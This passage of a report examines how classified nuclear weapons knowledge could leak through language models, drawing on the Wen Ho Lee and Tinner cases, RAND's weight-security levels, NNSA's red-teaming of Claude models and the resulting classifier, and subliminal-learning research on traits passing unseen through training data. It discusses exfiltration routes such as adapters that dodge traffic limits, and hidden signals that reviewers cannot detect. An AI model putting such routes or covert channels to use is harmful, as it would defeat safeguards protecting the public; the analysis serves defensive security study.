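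Stephen Younger, who ran the nuclear weapons programme at Los Alamos, explained that even the largest computers cannot handle all the physics, so designers have to simplify. His *Written Statement* (Younger, 2000) calls the knowledge of which simplifications are "good enough" one of the most sensitive parts of weapons design. American scientists acquired that knowledge over decades by comparing their calculations with the results of more than 1,000 nuclear tests. One program that Lee copied contained "normalization factors", numbers that tie its predictions to weapons the United States had tested.

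A canteen can show how such a factor works. Suppose that a program predicts soup sales in Building 12 from the weather forecast. It predicted 100 bowls for one Thursday and 200 for another, but the canteen sold 120 and 265. The programmer decides to multiply every prediction by a factor k, and picks the k that makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible:

k = (m₁c₁ + m₂c₂) / (c₁² + c₂²) = (12,000 + 53,000) / 50,000 = 1.3

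where c₁ and c₂ are the predictions and m₁ and m₂ the real sales. If the sales records are secret, the secret has now shaped the number 1.3. A thief who copies the program gets better predictions without ever seeing the records, and cannot work back from 1.3 to 120 and 265.

Training a language model also adjusts numbers to reduce the error on known examples, but it adjusts billions of them, which together can hold whole books, while a single factor can't hold even one sales record. The programmer also knows what the 1.3 is for and can delete it without breaking the rest of the program, though the predictions get worse. In a language model, nobody can find and delete only the weights that hold one test result.

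### Classifying the parts

Much of the physics in a weapons code is in university textbooks. For the rest, the Code of Federal Regulations sets presumptions about what is classified. Plutonium's properties at ordinary temperature and pressure are presumed unclassified, but its properties in a nuclear explosion are presumed to be Restricted Data if they are useful mainly for designing weapons.

The indictment lists 19 archive files, 15 of them Secret and four Confidential, and often describes their contents. The last column below is an analogy with a language model.

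| Part | Classification among Lee's files | Nearest equivalent in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Unclassified, Confidential or Secret, depending on the program | The program that runs the model |
| Input files for weapons | Confidential or Secret | The prompt and any retrieved documents |
| Material data and fitted factors | Some material data unclassified, some Secret; the program with the fitted factors Secret | The weights |
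| Output | Confidential, for images from simulations of one device | The answers |

Under the inheritance rule, each archive was classified at the level of its most sensitive file. One archive held ten unclassified files, one Confidential file and one Secret file, so the whole archive was Secret. Anyone with the right authority could still unpack it and use the ten unclassified files freely, but a model's weights cannot be unpacked in this way.

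Because scientists can read the source code, they can also write versions for different purposes. One of the design codes had a supercomputer version and a workstation version that left out some of the physics, both classified Secret. The archives also contained an unclassified program for comparing calculations with test results. Los Alamos licenses MCNP, a program that simulates how neutrons and other particles move through matter, to reactor engineers and medical physicists, subject to export controls. A laboratory can make an unclassified version of a code by removing the classified parts. The reliable way to make an unclassified version of a language model is to train another one without the classified documents.

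### Protect as Restricted Data

A simulation can produce thousands of pages of numbers, too many for a classifier to read, and only a few might reveal anything secret. The laboratories therefore marked such printouts "Protect as Restricted Data", or PARD, which was a handling rule, not a classification level. A 1995 Los Alamos manual reserved the marking for output that was "not readily recognized as classified or unclassified" because it had so much data and so little that might be secret. *Files in Question in Los Alamos Case Were Reclassified* (Broad, 2000) reports that scientists could leave PARD printouts on their desks overnight and didn't have to record their destruction, but had to keep them in a secure area. This didn't always work, and a former weapons designer recalled a flurry of PARD paper blowing out of an open laboratory window.

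A manual from the Department of Energy (1999) required readers of PARD output to have a Q clearance and a need-to-know. Only paper could be marked PARD, and the same numbers counted as Secret/Restricted Data while they were still in the computer. That rule would have mattered a great deal in Lee's case, since he copied electronic files, but the manual dates from August 1999, after he had lost his job. Los Alamos had earlier used PARD for computer files, as the fifth of nine levels.

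The department abolished PARD on 30 June 2002, having come to see it as antiquated and risky. Output from a classified computer now needs a review unless someone has already reviewed it or marked it as a working paper. A working paper gets the protection required for the most sensitive information it might contain. Unreviewed material therefore starts at the top of the scale of protection rather than in the middle, as it did under PARD.

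### How Lee copied the files

Lee, a naturalised American born in Taiwan, worked from 1980 in X Division, the part of Los Alamos that designs thermonuclear weapons. The laboratory's computer network had a secure section and an open one. Scientists often ran unclassified calculations on the powerful secure machines and then moved the results back to the open section. To allow this, the system let any user with a Q clearance transfer a file by declaring it unclassified, and it did not check whether the declaration was true.

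In 1993 and 1994 Lee collected classified files into the 19 archives, marked most of them as unclassified, and put them in his directories on the open network. He then copied them to tapes on a colleague's computer outside the division. Attorney General Reno and FBI director Freeh told Congress in their joint *Statement for the Record* (2000) that the work took nearly 40 hours over 70 days. By 1997 the laboratory allowed tape drives on the secure network, and Lee copied the newest version of one of the design codes directly from that network to another tape.

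The archives stayed on the open network until early 1999, when Lee deleted them after the FBI interviewed him. Cheryl Wampler, a computer expert at the laboratory, testified that the archives had been "open to not-very-sophisticated hackers on the Internet", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prosecutors Raise Stakes in Nuclear Secrets Case*. The FBI found no direct evidence that Lee had given classified information to a foreign government.

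Route Fifty's *Data from classified system fuels legal debate in Wen Ho Lee case* (2000) reports that Lee had copied at least 806 megabytes, the equivalent of more than 400,000 pages. The files he copied were slightly larger than the plain text of Sandia's first contribution to Chandler. The largest Chandler model takes up about 170 times as much space as Lee's files, but it would fit on a pocket-sized drive.

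Ten of the tapes held Restricted Data, and the indictment listed seven of those as missing. Route Fifty counted 15 tapes and nine missing, perhaps because it included some that the indictment left out. Lee said he had destroyed the missing tapes. During the plea negotiations, he disclosed he had also made copies, so there might have been 14 or more tapes to find.

### The prosecution

The FBI had already investigated Lee twice, after a 1982 phone call to a scientist under investigation and a 1994 meeting with a foreign weapons designer. It opened another investigation in 1996, suspecting that he had given China secret information about the W-88, an American warhead. Agents found a list of the copied files while searching his office in March 1999, and Los Alamos dismissed him on 8 March. The Congressional Research Service's *China* recounts that the wider scandal over security at the laboratories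 also helped lead Congress to create NNSA, which opened a year later.

A grand jury indicted Lee on 59 counts in December 1999. Prosecutors did not charge him with espionage, but most of the counts they brought under the Atomic Energy Act alleged that he intended to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and he faced a possible life sentence. The court denied him bail. He spent his detention in solitary confinement, at first with one hour a week for a family visit. He wore ankle chains even when meeting his lawyers in a secure room at the courthouse, and the jail did not let him exercise unshackled until July 2000.

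Robert Vrooman, a former head of counterintelligence at Los Alamos, told a U.S. Senate hearing that whenever investigators discussed Lee's motive, "it came down to his ethnicity". The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001) rejected the charge of ethnic profiling and said that Lee's own conduct had given investigators reason to suspect him. It also called the investigation inept and asked whether the harsh conditions of Lee's detention were meant to force a confession.

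Lee's lawyers used the PARD marking in his defence, arguing that he had protected the files well enough for material that the laboratory itself rated five out of nine. All the files that he copied in 1993 and 1994 seem to have been either unclassified or PARD at the time, and officials assigned the Secret and Confidential levels only after the investigation had begun. Broad explains that PARD material was classified by definition but had no assigned level, so the Congressional Research Service goes too far in describing the information as "not classified at the time". Both sides also accepted that the files contained nuclear secrets, which were Restricted Data under the born secret doctrine however they were marked. The marking mattered more as evidence of what Lee thought he was copying, because the prosecutors had to prove intent.

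By August 2000 the government's case looked weaker. An FBI agent had testified that Lee lied to a colleague about why he wanted to use the colleague's computer, and the agent now admitted that this testimony was wrong. Judge James Parker ordered Lee's release on strict conditions, but an appeals court put the order on hold. Parker also ruled that the defence could use classified evidence, including the source codes. To refute the claim that the files were mostly public, prosecutors would have had to discuss in open court which parts were not.

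Instead, they made a deal, and on 13 September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully retaining national defence information. In *Factual Basis for Plea of Dr. Wen Ho Lee*, Lee (2000) admitted to using an unsecure computer to download one archive onto one tape, and to keeping the tape where he knew it was not allowed. He also agreed to answer questions about the missing tapes under oath. He went free after 278 days in custody, with an apology from Parker, who said that the executive branch had led him astray. The tapes were still missing in December 2001, when the Senate committee concluded in its report that the whole truth would probably never be known.

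### How much the files were worth

At the first bail hearings, Younger testified that the files could "change the global strategic balance" in the wrong hands. In August 2000 the defence called John Richter, who had designed weapons at Los Alamos for decades and had later studied foreign weapons for the Department of Energy's intelligence office. He reportedly testified that he considered at least 99 per cent of the information on the tapes unclassified, which seemed to contradict Younger completely.

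Both men testified under oath at the U.S. Senate hearing that October, and their disagreement turned out to be narrower than it had first appeared. Richter said the 99 per cent applied only to the source codes, which he called very slightly classified because they describe physics that goes back as far as the 17th century. He agreed with Younger that the material data was classified, that some of it could come only from nuclear tests, and that the input files contained designs nobody could find in the open literature.

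They still disagreed about the codes. Younger accepted that most of the individual physics was public, but he thought the particular combination of approximations was secret, and that experienced physicists could waste a great deal of time looking for one that was both accurate and fast enough. Both men could be right, since physics that is public may still take years to combine into a working code. If so, Richter's percentage is a poor measure of what the codes were worth. The same problem would arise if a developer defended a model by showing that 99 per cent of its answers were in textbooks.

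Richter and Younger also disagreed about who could use the files. Richter compared an input file to part of a recipe, which is of little use without a kitchen, the ingredients and a skilled cook. He guessed that the drawings, specifications and material-processing instructions needed to build one of these weapons would fill about a foot of shelf space, and none of that was on the tapes. He expected established nuclear powers to look at the American designs with interest and carry on with their own. He judged the effect on the United States "marginally harmful, at worst", though he had told Parker that the files might shift a regional balance. Younger agreed that a country would still need nuclear material, manufacturing skill and capable scientists. But he thought the files could help such a country design a crude but effective weapon without testing it, and help an existing nuclear power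 look for weaknesses in American weapons.

Other experts were just as divided. Harold Agnew, a former Los Alamos director, thought the tapes would be of very limited use to any country that already had nuclear weapons. Paul Robinson, testifying for the government, insisted that the missing tapes contained everything needed to design a working thermonuclear weapon, though he conceded that building one would be hard. In his *Memorandum Opinion* (2000) for the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico, Parker found all of them credible and decided it was no longer indisputable that the tapes held the "crown jewels" of the weapons programme. According to Reno and Freeh, the defence experts conceded that they had not reviewed the tapes, a weakness that Parker's opinion does not dwell on.

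Younger could form his opinion without the missing tapes because he had detailed listings of the files. Investigators could establish almost exactly what was gone because Lee kept an index at home and the laboratory's computers had recorded what he moved. If a model trained on classified nuclear weapons data were stolen, investigators could list the training documents but not what the model had retained from them. Experts would therefore have even more to disagree about than they did in Lee's case, where the files were known.

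### What carries over to weights

Provisional marking is easy to apply to a model's answers. A chat tool can produce more text in a day than a laboratory's classifiers can read in a month, so the operator can mark every answer with the highest level and category it might contain until someone reviews it. Using the PARD (Protect as Restricted Data) version of this practice would be a mistake, because it relied on secrets being rare and hard to spot in a mass of harmless numbers, while a model that answers a question about weapons picks out the relevant part and explains it.

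The 1995 definition of PARD fits weights well, since they are a huge volume of numbers in which nobody can readily recognise anything classified. Lee's lawyers made a similar argument about his files, saying that anything critical was buried in a mass of harmless data. But a thief can use weights without reading them, just as a thief can run a weapons code without reading it line by line. A laboratory should therefore assign the weights a classification level when it creates them. If it leaves them unmarked or puts them in a lower handling category, an employee who copies them could argue, as Lee did, that the laboratory had not treated them as important.

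The practice of keeping classified data separate from the code that uses it can also be applied to models, but only if the secrets stay out of the weights. With retrieval, the model is like an unclassified code and the documents are like its input files, so the laboratory can guard the documents and replace the model freely. Training on the documents removes that separation. The program that runs the model may still be public, but the weights combine what a weapons laboratory would keep in separate source codes, data files and input files, each with its own classification level. Keeping the trained changes in an adapter, which is a separate file, would restore some of the separation.

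A physicist can read a weapons code line by line, find the fitted factor and say which tests it came from, but nobody can review a model's weights this way. A laboratory also cannot safely let one cleared employee decide whether to release a model, as the Los Alamos network did with files, because a second person could not check the decision by reading the weights.

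## What a thief would gain: the Khan network's digital designs and a stolen model

Lee's missing tapes were never found, so the public never learned whether they would have helped a foreign weapons programme. More is known about the electronic weapon designs that investigators found with members of a smuggling network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, the engineer behind Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, also looked into what one of Khan's customers did with such designs.

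### The designs in Switzerland

Khan's network sold Libya equipment for a gas centrifuge plant to enrich uranium and also supplied plans for a nuclear weapon. When Libya gave up its programme in December 2003, it handed the plans to the IAEA. *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* (Albright, 2008) describes them as a nearly complete set of blueprints and manuals for a Chinese warhead from the 1960s.

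Investigators then turned to Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer, and his sons Urs and Marco, who had supplied centrifuge parts to the network. Swiss police searched their homes in November 2004 and seized paper and encrypted computer files. Prosecutors asked the IAEA for help with the technical material, and in spring 2006 its experts found weapon plans in it. The Swiss Parliament's *Affaire Tinner* (2009) puts these at 30 to 40 digital files, or 200 to 220 pages. American officials told the Swiss that the plans came from Pakistan's own weapons programme, that Khan had ordered digital copies, and that the Tinners had brought some into Switzerland. Albright reports that they included smaller and more advanced designs than the one in Libya. Pakistan denied that any foreigner had access to its designs.

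The Tinners had also worked for the CIA. According to a Swiss minister's letter, six American agents visited in June 2003 and copied all the family's electronic data. Albright thinks the Tinners never told the CIA about the weapon designs, so the agency may have held copies for almost three years without knowing it. Swiss police had to search the homes again in October 2006 because the originals of the data they had taken two years earlier were still there.

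Investigators could seal Libya's documents and ship them abroad, but they couldn't contain the network's electronic files that way. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), the IAEA warned that the electronic form made the network's information easier to use and spread, and called this "a matter of serious concern". Its director had pointed out that plans for both centrifuges and weapons would fit on one CD. According to Crail's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence*, the advanced design reportedly also turned up on computers in Bangkok and several other cities. Albright said in an interview carried by LAist that the Tinners might have hidden some copies and that other people might have the rest.

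### Forgotten copies

The United States offered to take the plans and let Swiss prosecutors consult them, but Swiss ministers never discussed the offer. In November 2007 they secretly ordered the destruction of all the evidence from the Tinners' homes, including papers unrelated to weapons. The justice ministry argued that sorting the files would take too many people, expose the secrets to more experts, and still leave doubt that every weapon plan was gone. Albright and Rietz, in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case*, put the loss at about 500 gigabytes, in 900,000 files. A parliamentary committee later called the order disproportionate, and a diplomat quoted by Crail suspected that its real purpose was to hide the family's work for Western intelligence.

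Officials finished destroying the files in June 2008, with the IAEA watching. That December, a prosecutor found 39 binders of copies, including weapon plans, in his office's archive. The police had made the set in 2006 to save the office some photocopying, and everyone had forgotten about it. More copies had gone to the courts with appeals.

The Swiss government asked the IAEA to take the sensitive papers, but the agency refused. It advised the Swiss to restrict access tightly during the criminal case and said that destroying the papers afterward would be safest, according to the Swiss Parliament's *Jahresbericht 2009* (2010). In June 2009, ministers decided to destroy 103 pages of weapon plans immediately. Officials destroyed most of the remaining copies after the judgments became final in 2013, according to TagesWoche's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files*, which lists only 58 pages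 on weapons. Albright and Rietz mention suspicions that the Tinners still had secret designs after their conviction in 2012.

### What Libya did with its plans

Libya received its weapon documents in late 2001 or early 2002. IAEA inspectors later visited military research institutes and workshops there and interviewed the staff. They found no sign that anyone had worked on a weapon, and concluded that Libya could not design or manufacture the components. The Swiss justice ministry (EJPD) nevertheless warned in *Fall Tinner* (2009) that people could build nuclear weapons from the Tinners' plans if these fell into the wrong hands.

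Libya had not managed to enrich uranium. A foreign expert worked on centrifuges with Libyan technicians from the early 1980s until 1992 without producing one that ran. The network then supplied 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more, and by October 2000 Libya had successfully tested a single machine for the first time. Libya also ordered 10,000 centrifuges of a better type, but the parts that arrived did not include the rotors. Albright says the weapon design was ideal for Khan to offer as an incentive to buy the much more expensive centrifuges, which suggests Khan thought the main difficulty was enriching uranium.

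Libya is only one case, and it ended its weapons programme within about two years of receiving the documents. It is not publicly known whether Iran or North Korea, which also bought from Khan, received the advanced design. Either could have done far more with it than Libya did.

### Asking questions of a stolen archive

Unlike the blueprints Libya's engineers had, a model trained on a laboratory's archive could answer questions. It could explain an abbreviation, reply in Arabic, or suggest why a part had come out wrong. It could also draw on more material than any thief could read.

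A thief with the documents can now get most of the help a stolen model would give, so the model's advantage over the documents is smaller than it seems. Anyone can download an open model, connect it to a stolen archive through retrieval, and ask questions in any major language. At the earlier estimate of their length, the documents in Terrier, the Los Alamos search tool, would come to about 80 gigabytes of plain text, less than the file of a model with 70 billion weights.

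Documents are also easier to verify than a model's answers. A report has a date, an author and a classification marking, which a model's answer lacks, and a buyer can compare it with other reports. The book experiments showed that a model can fill gaps with convincing inventions. A thief who uses retrieval can at least check each answer against the source document.

A thief who could choose between a well-indexed archive and a model trained on it would therefore usually gain more from the archive. The model is the better target when it is easier to reach. Chandler's design sends weights between laboratories but leaves each laboratory's documents in place, so someone who steals the model at Livermore might learn something from Sandia reports that were never held there.

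### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argue that weapons work depends heavily on tacit knowledge, meaning skill and judgement that people cannot fully put into words. Designers acquire it by working alongside experienced colleagues. If that is right, stolen texts are less useful than they seem, and a country that stopped designing weapons for long enough could partly lose the ability to do it.

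History offers some support for the theory that weapons designs are hard to use without tacit knowledge. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American bomb by 1945, but Soviet scientists didn't test a copy until 1949. Much of that time went into producing the plutonium, however, so a lack of tacit knowledge doesn't explain the whole delay. Libya's experience doesn't fit any simple version of the theory, because a foreign expert worked there in person for ten years and the centrifuges still didn't work.

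A model trained on laboratory records might carry more of this knowledge than a blueprint does, because a blueprint shows only what the designers settled on, while an archive also records what they tried and gave up. For example, a new cook could learn from the recipe for the lentil soup in Building 12 to simmer the lentils until they are soft. Thirty years of kitchen logs would also show how often the lentils burned, in which pot, and what the cooks changed afterwards. A model trained on all the logs might pick up a pattern that no cook had noticed. Transcripts of the Los Alamos videos of veteran experts could add some of what those experts never wrote down, though the public accounts do not mention anyone training a model on them.

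Other tacit knowledge never reaches the archive, such as a machinist's ability to hear that a cut is going wrong. The model also depends on what its user reports. An experienced engineer would mention the odd colour of a sample, but a beginner may not realise that it matters, and then the model diagnoses the wrong fault. As I read the theory, a stolen model would be something like a well-read colleague on the telephone who has never been in the workshop.

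### The Nth Country Experiment

An American experiment tested how much of this knowledge a first design requires. It ran from May 1964 to April 1967 at the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, the forerunner of Livermore. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) names three participants, all physicists with recent doctorates and little or no experience of nuclear physics. The laboratory asked them to design a credible weapon from public information, with computer support.

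The participants in the Nth Country Experiment succeeded in designing a nuclear weapon after three person-years of work. They learned that their device, if built, would have had about the force of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's* (2003). Although they had started from public sources, the law treated their results as born secret. *Re-examining The Nth Country Experiment* (Wellerstein, 2012) summarises the official report as saying that essentially no secrets were left in designing nuclear weapons.

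A stolen simple design would therefore save a government with a few good physicists roughly three person-years at most, which is very little next to the effort of producing plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The physicists in the experiment did not have to obtain fissile material, make any parts or test the result, and tacit knowledge should matter most at these stages, so the experiment contradicts MacKenzie and Spinardi less than it first appears to.

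The ceiling does not apply to a compact missile warhead, which is much harder to design than a first crude bomb. Crail thought the advanced design from Switzerland might considerably shorten that work. A model trained on production records could also help with the fissile material, though it could not supply the rotors that Libya was missing.

### Who would gain most

A terrorist group could not run an enrichment plant, so it would gain little from either documents or a model unless it already had fissile material. If it did, it might benefit more than any other thief from a model that could teach its members at any hour, because it would have few experts. The lack of experts would also make it the least able to notice the model's errors.

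A new nuclear state that can already enrich uranium or make plutonium would probably gain the most. Its engineers could describe real problems to the model and test the answers in their own workshops. Albright thought Iran and North Korea were struggling to make a warhead small enough for their missiles. A model that helped such a programme avoid a few dead ends could save it years, even if many of its answers were unreliable.

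An established nuclear power already has its own weapon designs, so it would use a stolen model to look for weaknesses in American weapons, as Younger warned in the Lee case, or to help judge whether another stolen report was genuine. It has physicists who could catch answers the model made up, and its intelligence service would be the most likely to carry out the theft.

All of this is argument by analogy. Researchers would measure a model's uplift, meaning how much it improves people's performance, by giving the same tasks to people with and without it. Public results for nuclear work are scarce. OpenAI's December 2024 system card for o1, the predecessor of the o3 model at Los Alamos, concluded that o1 could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear weapon, but acknowledged that OpenAI could not use classified information in its tests, which limited what they could show. Models have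 improved so much since then that the result is weak evidence about those of late 2026. Anthropic left nuclear testing of Claude Opus 4 to NNSA, according to the model's May 2025 system card, and did not publish the results.

The public record contains no study from 2025 or 2026 that tests a model trained on classified nuclear weapons data. A laboratory could repeat the Nth Country Experiment, giving one team an open model and the documents and another team only the trained model. The results would almost certainly be classified.

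### RAND's security levels

The research organisation RAND set out five security levels for model weights in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level corresponds to the strongest attacker that the defences are likely to stop:

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional hacker looking for opportunities | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
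| 3 | A criminal gang or an insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | A standard operation by a leading state cyber service | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
| 5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable services | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

A nuclear-trained model would belong at level 5, since a foreign government might well make stealing it a top priority. Commercial developers would find that level hard to reach alone. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on protecting the know-how behind AI models, says the top two levels are likely to require measures such as isolated facilities and government-standard vetting, possibly with the government's help. The weapons laboratories already have such facilities and vetting, though Lee showed what an insider could do despite them.

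Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast weights, which an organisation can keep on a few secured servers, with know-how, which is spread across documents, conversations and people's heads. They recommend compartmentalising know-how so that few people know all of it, much as the laboratories have long done with weapons knowledge. Training puts part of that knowledge into a single file. That file is easier to guard than thousands of people and cabinets, but a thief who gets past the guards once gets all the knowledge it contains.

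The size of a model's file offers some protection. If an operator limits outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, a model with 70 billion weights takes 13 days to copy, which gives security staff time to notice. A 100-page report in plain text takes about two seconds. The 42-million-weight adapter described earlier takes 11 minutes, and a thief needs only the adapter if the base model is public. Keeping secrets in a small adapter lets a laboratory lock them away, but it also makes them easier to steal. An employee who can plug in a portable drive can bypass the traffic limit entirely.

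No security level helps after a model is stolen, because the operator cannot withdraw the copied file and the thief can run it for years on private hardware, where no one else can see the queries. CSIS points out that thieves might avoid the isolated weapons networks and go through partner companies and shared research systems instead. A nuclear-trained model should never be on those systems, but it could end up there without the operator knowing, just as the Swiss government did not realize that the prosecutor's archive contained weapon plans.

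## How classified knowledge could reach commercial models: the Anthropic nuclear classifier and distillation experiments

Classified knowledge can also leave a laboratory without being stolen, through ordinary work between the government and the companies that supply its models. In at least one case, officials have deliberately shared some of what they know. NNSA experts began testing Anthropic's Claude models in April 2024, then gave the company guidance for a program designed to detect conversations about making nuclear weapons.

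### NNSA's tests and the classifier

According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, the testers started with Claude 3 Sonnet and moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot due to run until February 2025. They red-teamed the model, trying to get dangerous answers out of it, in a top secret environment. Anthropic believed this was a first for a frontier model. The setting makes sense because only someone who knows the secrets can tell whether an answer is right. Anthropic did not publish the findings.

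After a year of this, NNSA gave the company a list of indicators that help distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic says the agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed the company's staff to see it. A vaguer list is safer to share but causes more false alarms. Suppose the secret is that the canteen in Building 12 serves lentil soup on Thursdays. An official could tell a guard to report anyone who asks about the weekday menu, and the guard would learn only that the menu matters. Telling the guard to report questions about lentils would lead to fewer reports of innocent people, but it would give away half the secret.

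Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories as a spam filter does. The company could not show NNSA its users' conversations, and NNSA could not share everything it knew, so they tested the classifier on invented conversations. Anthropic took example prompts from the agency, generated hundreds more (over 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*), ran them through the classifier, and asked NNSA whether the labels were right. It then made changes and repeated the process.

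In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the worrying prompts, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly. Those figures reveal the make-up of the test. All the errors were missed worrying prompts, so

share of worrying prompts × 5.2% = 3.8%

and the share was about 73 per cent. Out of 300 prompts, that leaves roughly 80 harmless ones, and zero false alarms in 80 tries is compatible with a true rate of nearly 4 per cent. Real traffic has the opposite mix. If one conversation in 10,000 were worrying and the false-alarm rate were 1 per cent, the classifier would flag about 100 harmless conversations for every worrying one. The score may also be flattering because Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes the company as using the synthetic prompts both to train the classifier and to test it.

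The classifier produced some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a portion of Claude's traffic. It flagged conversations about nuclear news from the Middle East, which were cleared by a second step that summarises several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red team, whose members did not know it was running. The company gave no error rates for real conversations.

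Heidy Khlaaf, a nuclear safety specialist quoted in AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan*, considers the classifier moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. That goes too far, since a model might assemble a dangerous answer from public physics, and that answer could be born secret. But filtering conversations doesn't keep secrets out of the model's weights. As far as anyone has said, NNSA's indicators shaped only the classifier, not Claude.

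### Unauthorised routes

No public report describes classified nuclear data reaching a commercial model by accident. It could happen as companies build, repair and improve their models.

The most direct route is a file of weights. A laboratory might train a copy of a company's model on Restricted Data, and an engineer might send the copy back for repair when it misbehaves. The company would then have whatever the model learned from the data, and could even merge those weights into its next release. If the laboratory classifies the weights from the start, nobody can treat them as company property being returned. Adapters are easier to overlook, since one with 42 million weights takes up 84 megabytes and could be sent in a folder of settings files.

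Commercial software also tends to send its maker crash reports, usage statistics and sometimes samples of conversations. An isolated network blocks these transmissions, but classified information could still get out if something breaks and a support engineer asks for a diagnostic file. A crash report can contain whatever was in memory, including a classified prompt. It is safer to release a short fixed list of items, such as the software version and the error code, than to search a long report for secrets.

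Developers often use user ratings to train a reward model, which grades answers during reinforcement learning. If a laboratory trained a reward model on classified conversations and sent only that model to the company, it would still have sent a model trained on nuclear weapons information. A contract may forbid the company to train on government data, but the person approving the transfer might not think of a reward model as data. The ratings should stay on the classified network with the conversations, even though they look harmless on their own.

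Synthetic data, which is text that one model writes to train another, could carry classified information to a company. A laboratory might ask a nuclear-trained model for physics practice problems and share them with the company, and one problem might include a realistic number. A reviewer has to spot that number and check the whole set for classification by compilation. Generating the problems with a model that was never trained on the archive avoids this risk. Distillation goes further because the company trains its own model to imitate the nuclear-trained one, using either that model's answers or the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. Laboratories can guard against this by giving no outside developer access to the nuclear-trained model.

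Test results can reveal classified information. One yes-or-no verdict holds at most one bit, but 20 verdicts can identify one possibility among 2²⁰, or about a million. A company that chose its own questions and saw every verdict could therefore infer classified answers. This could happen unintentionally, because adjusting a model until the government's score improves has a similar effect. NNSA can limit this by choosing the questions itself, allowing few rounds and returning one overall judgement. Withholding results from the public does not keep them from the company. Anthropic evidently received some findings from the 2024 pilot, since it planned to share them with scientific laboratories.

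Code fixes are probably the easiest route to guard. A programmer who repairs commercial software on a classified network may want to send the fix to the software's maker, and the fix may include a test with real dimensions or a fitted factor like the 1.3 in the soup forecast. But a reviewer can read all of a ten-line fix before it leaves the network. The programmer can also describe the fault in general terms and let someone outside write the repair.

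A person could carry classified knowledge into a commercial model without any data crossing the network. OpenAI promised that researchers with clearances would advise on its work with the laboratories, and such people may also work on commercial models. One of them might learn at a laboratory that a published approach does not work, and months later leave papers on it out of a training set without quite remembering why. The law forbids disclosure, but it does little to stop someone from acting on a half-remembered lesson. A company could keep cleared staff away from choosing data and grading answers in nuclear physics, but that work would then lose the few people who know the subject.

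### Subliminal learning

Reviewers look for secrets in what a text says, but in 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that text can also carry a signal that no reader can see. In this effect, which they called subliminal learning, a teacher model passes a trait to a student model through training data unrelated to the trait. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) carefully repeated the experiment on open models in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*.

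The researchers give the teacher a standing instruction, for example that it loves owls. The teacher then continues lists of random numbers 30,000 times. The researchers discard any output that is not a properly formatted list, keep 10,000 of the rest, and use them to train an adapter for the student, a fresh copy of the same base model that never receives the instruction. A control student trains on lists from a model with no instruction. The researchers then ask both students about their favourite animals.

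The replication also tested preferences for actors and politicians. In one case, a student built on Alibaba's Qwen named Donald Trump in about 78 per cent of its answers, compared with 0.06 per cent for the control. Other results were weaker or reversed. Students trained on numbers from elephant-loving teachers became less likely to name elephants, and Ministral, a French model, showed almost no effect. When the teachers continued chess openings instead of number lists, the preference still transferred, but less strongly. The researchers also trained a simple program to tell lists with a hidden preference from ordinary ones. It did little better than guessing, scoring 53 per cent against 50.

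Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. As a model reads, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged these with and without the instruction and took the difference:

v = average activations with the instruction − average activations without it

Adding v to the activations of a model that has no instruction makes it behave much as if it had one. It also slightly changes which "random" numbers the model picks. A student trained to imitate those numbers can reduce its loss by acquiring something close to v, which also gives it the preference for owls. When the researchers removed v from the teacher while it was writing the lists, almost none of the preference passed to the student. This also explains why the teacher and student need to share a base model, because v has different side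 effects in a model with different weights. Vectors from the model OLMo made Qwen's number lists harder for OLMo to predict.

It is unclear how much of this would happen in ordinary development. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is a fragile by-product of training with adapters, of which LoRA is the most common kind. The effect grew and then shrank as they widened the adapter, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9 per cent without one, compared with 8.9 per cent before training. However, *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) cites an experiment in which biases passed between different model families when the teacher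 models wrote open-ended text instead of numbers.

The shared base matters for the laboratories because Chandler uses Llama and Nemotron, which many outside developers also build on. A company that trains a new base model would be less exposed than one that keeps updating the base a laboratory used.

### From traits to technical facts

The owl experiments transferred a preference between models, which does not show that technical facts can pass between them in the same way. The base model can already express a love of owls when given a one-line instruction, but no instruction can elicit a test result that was never in its training data.

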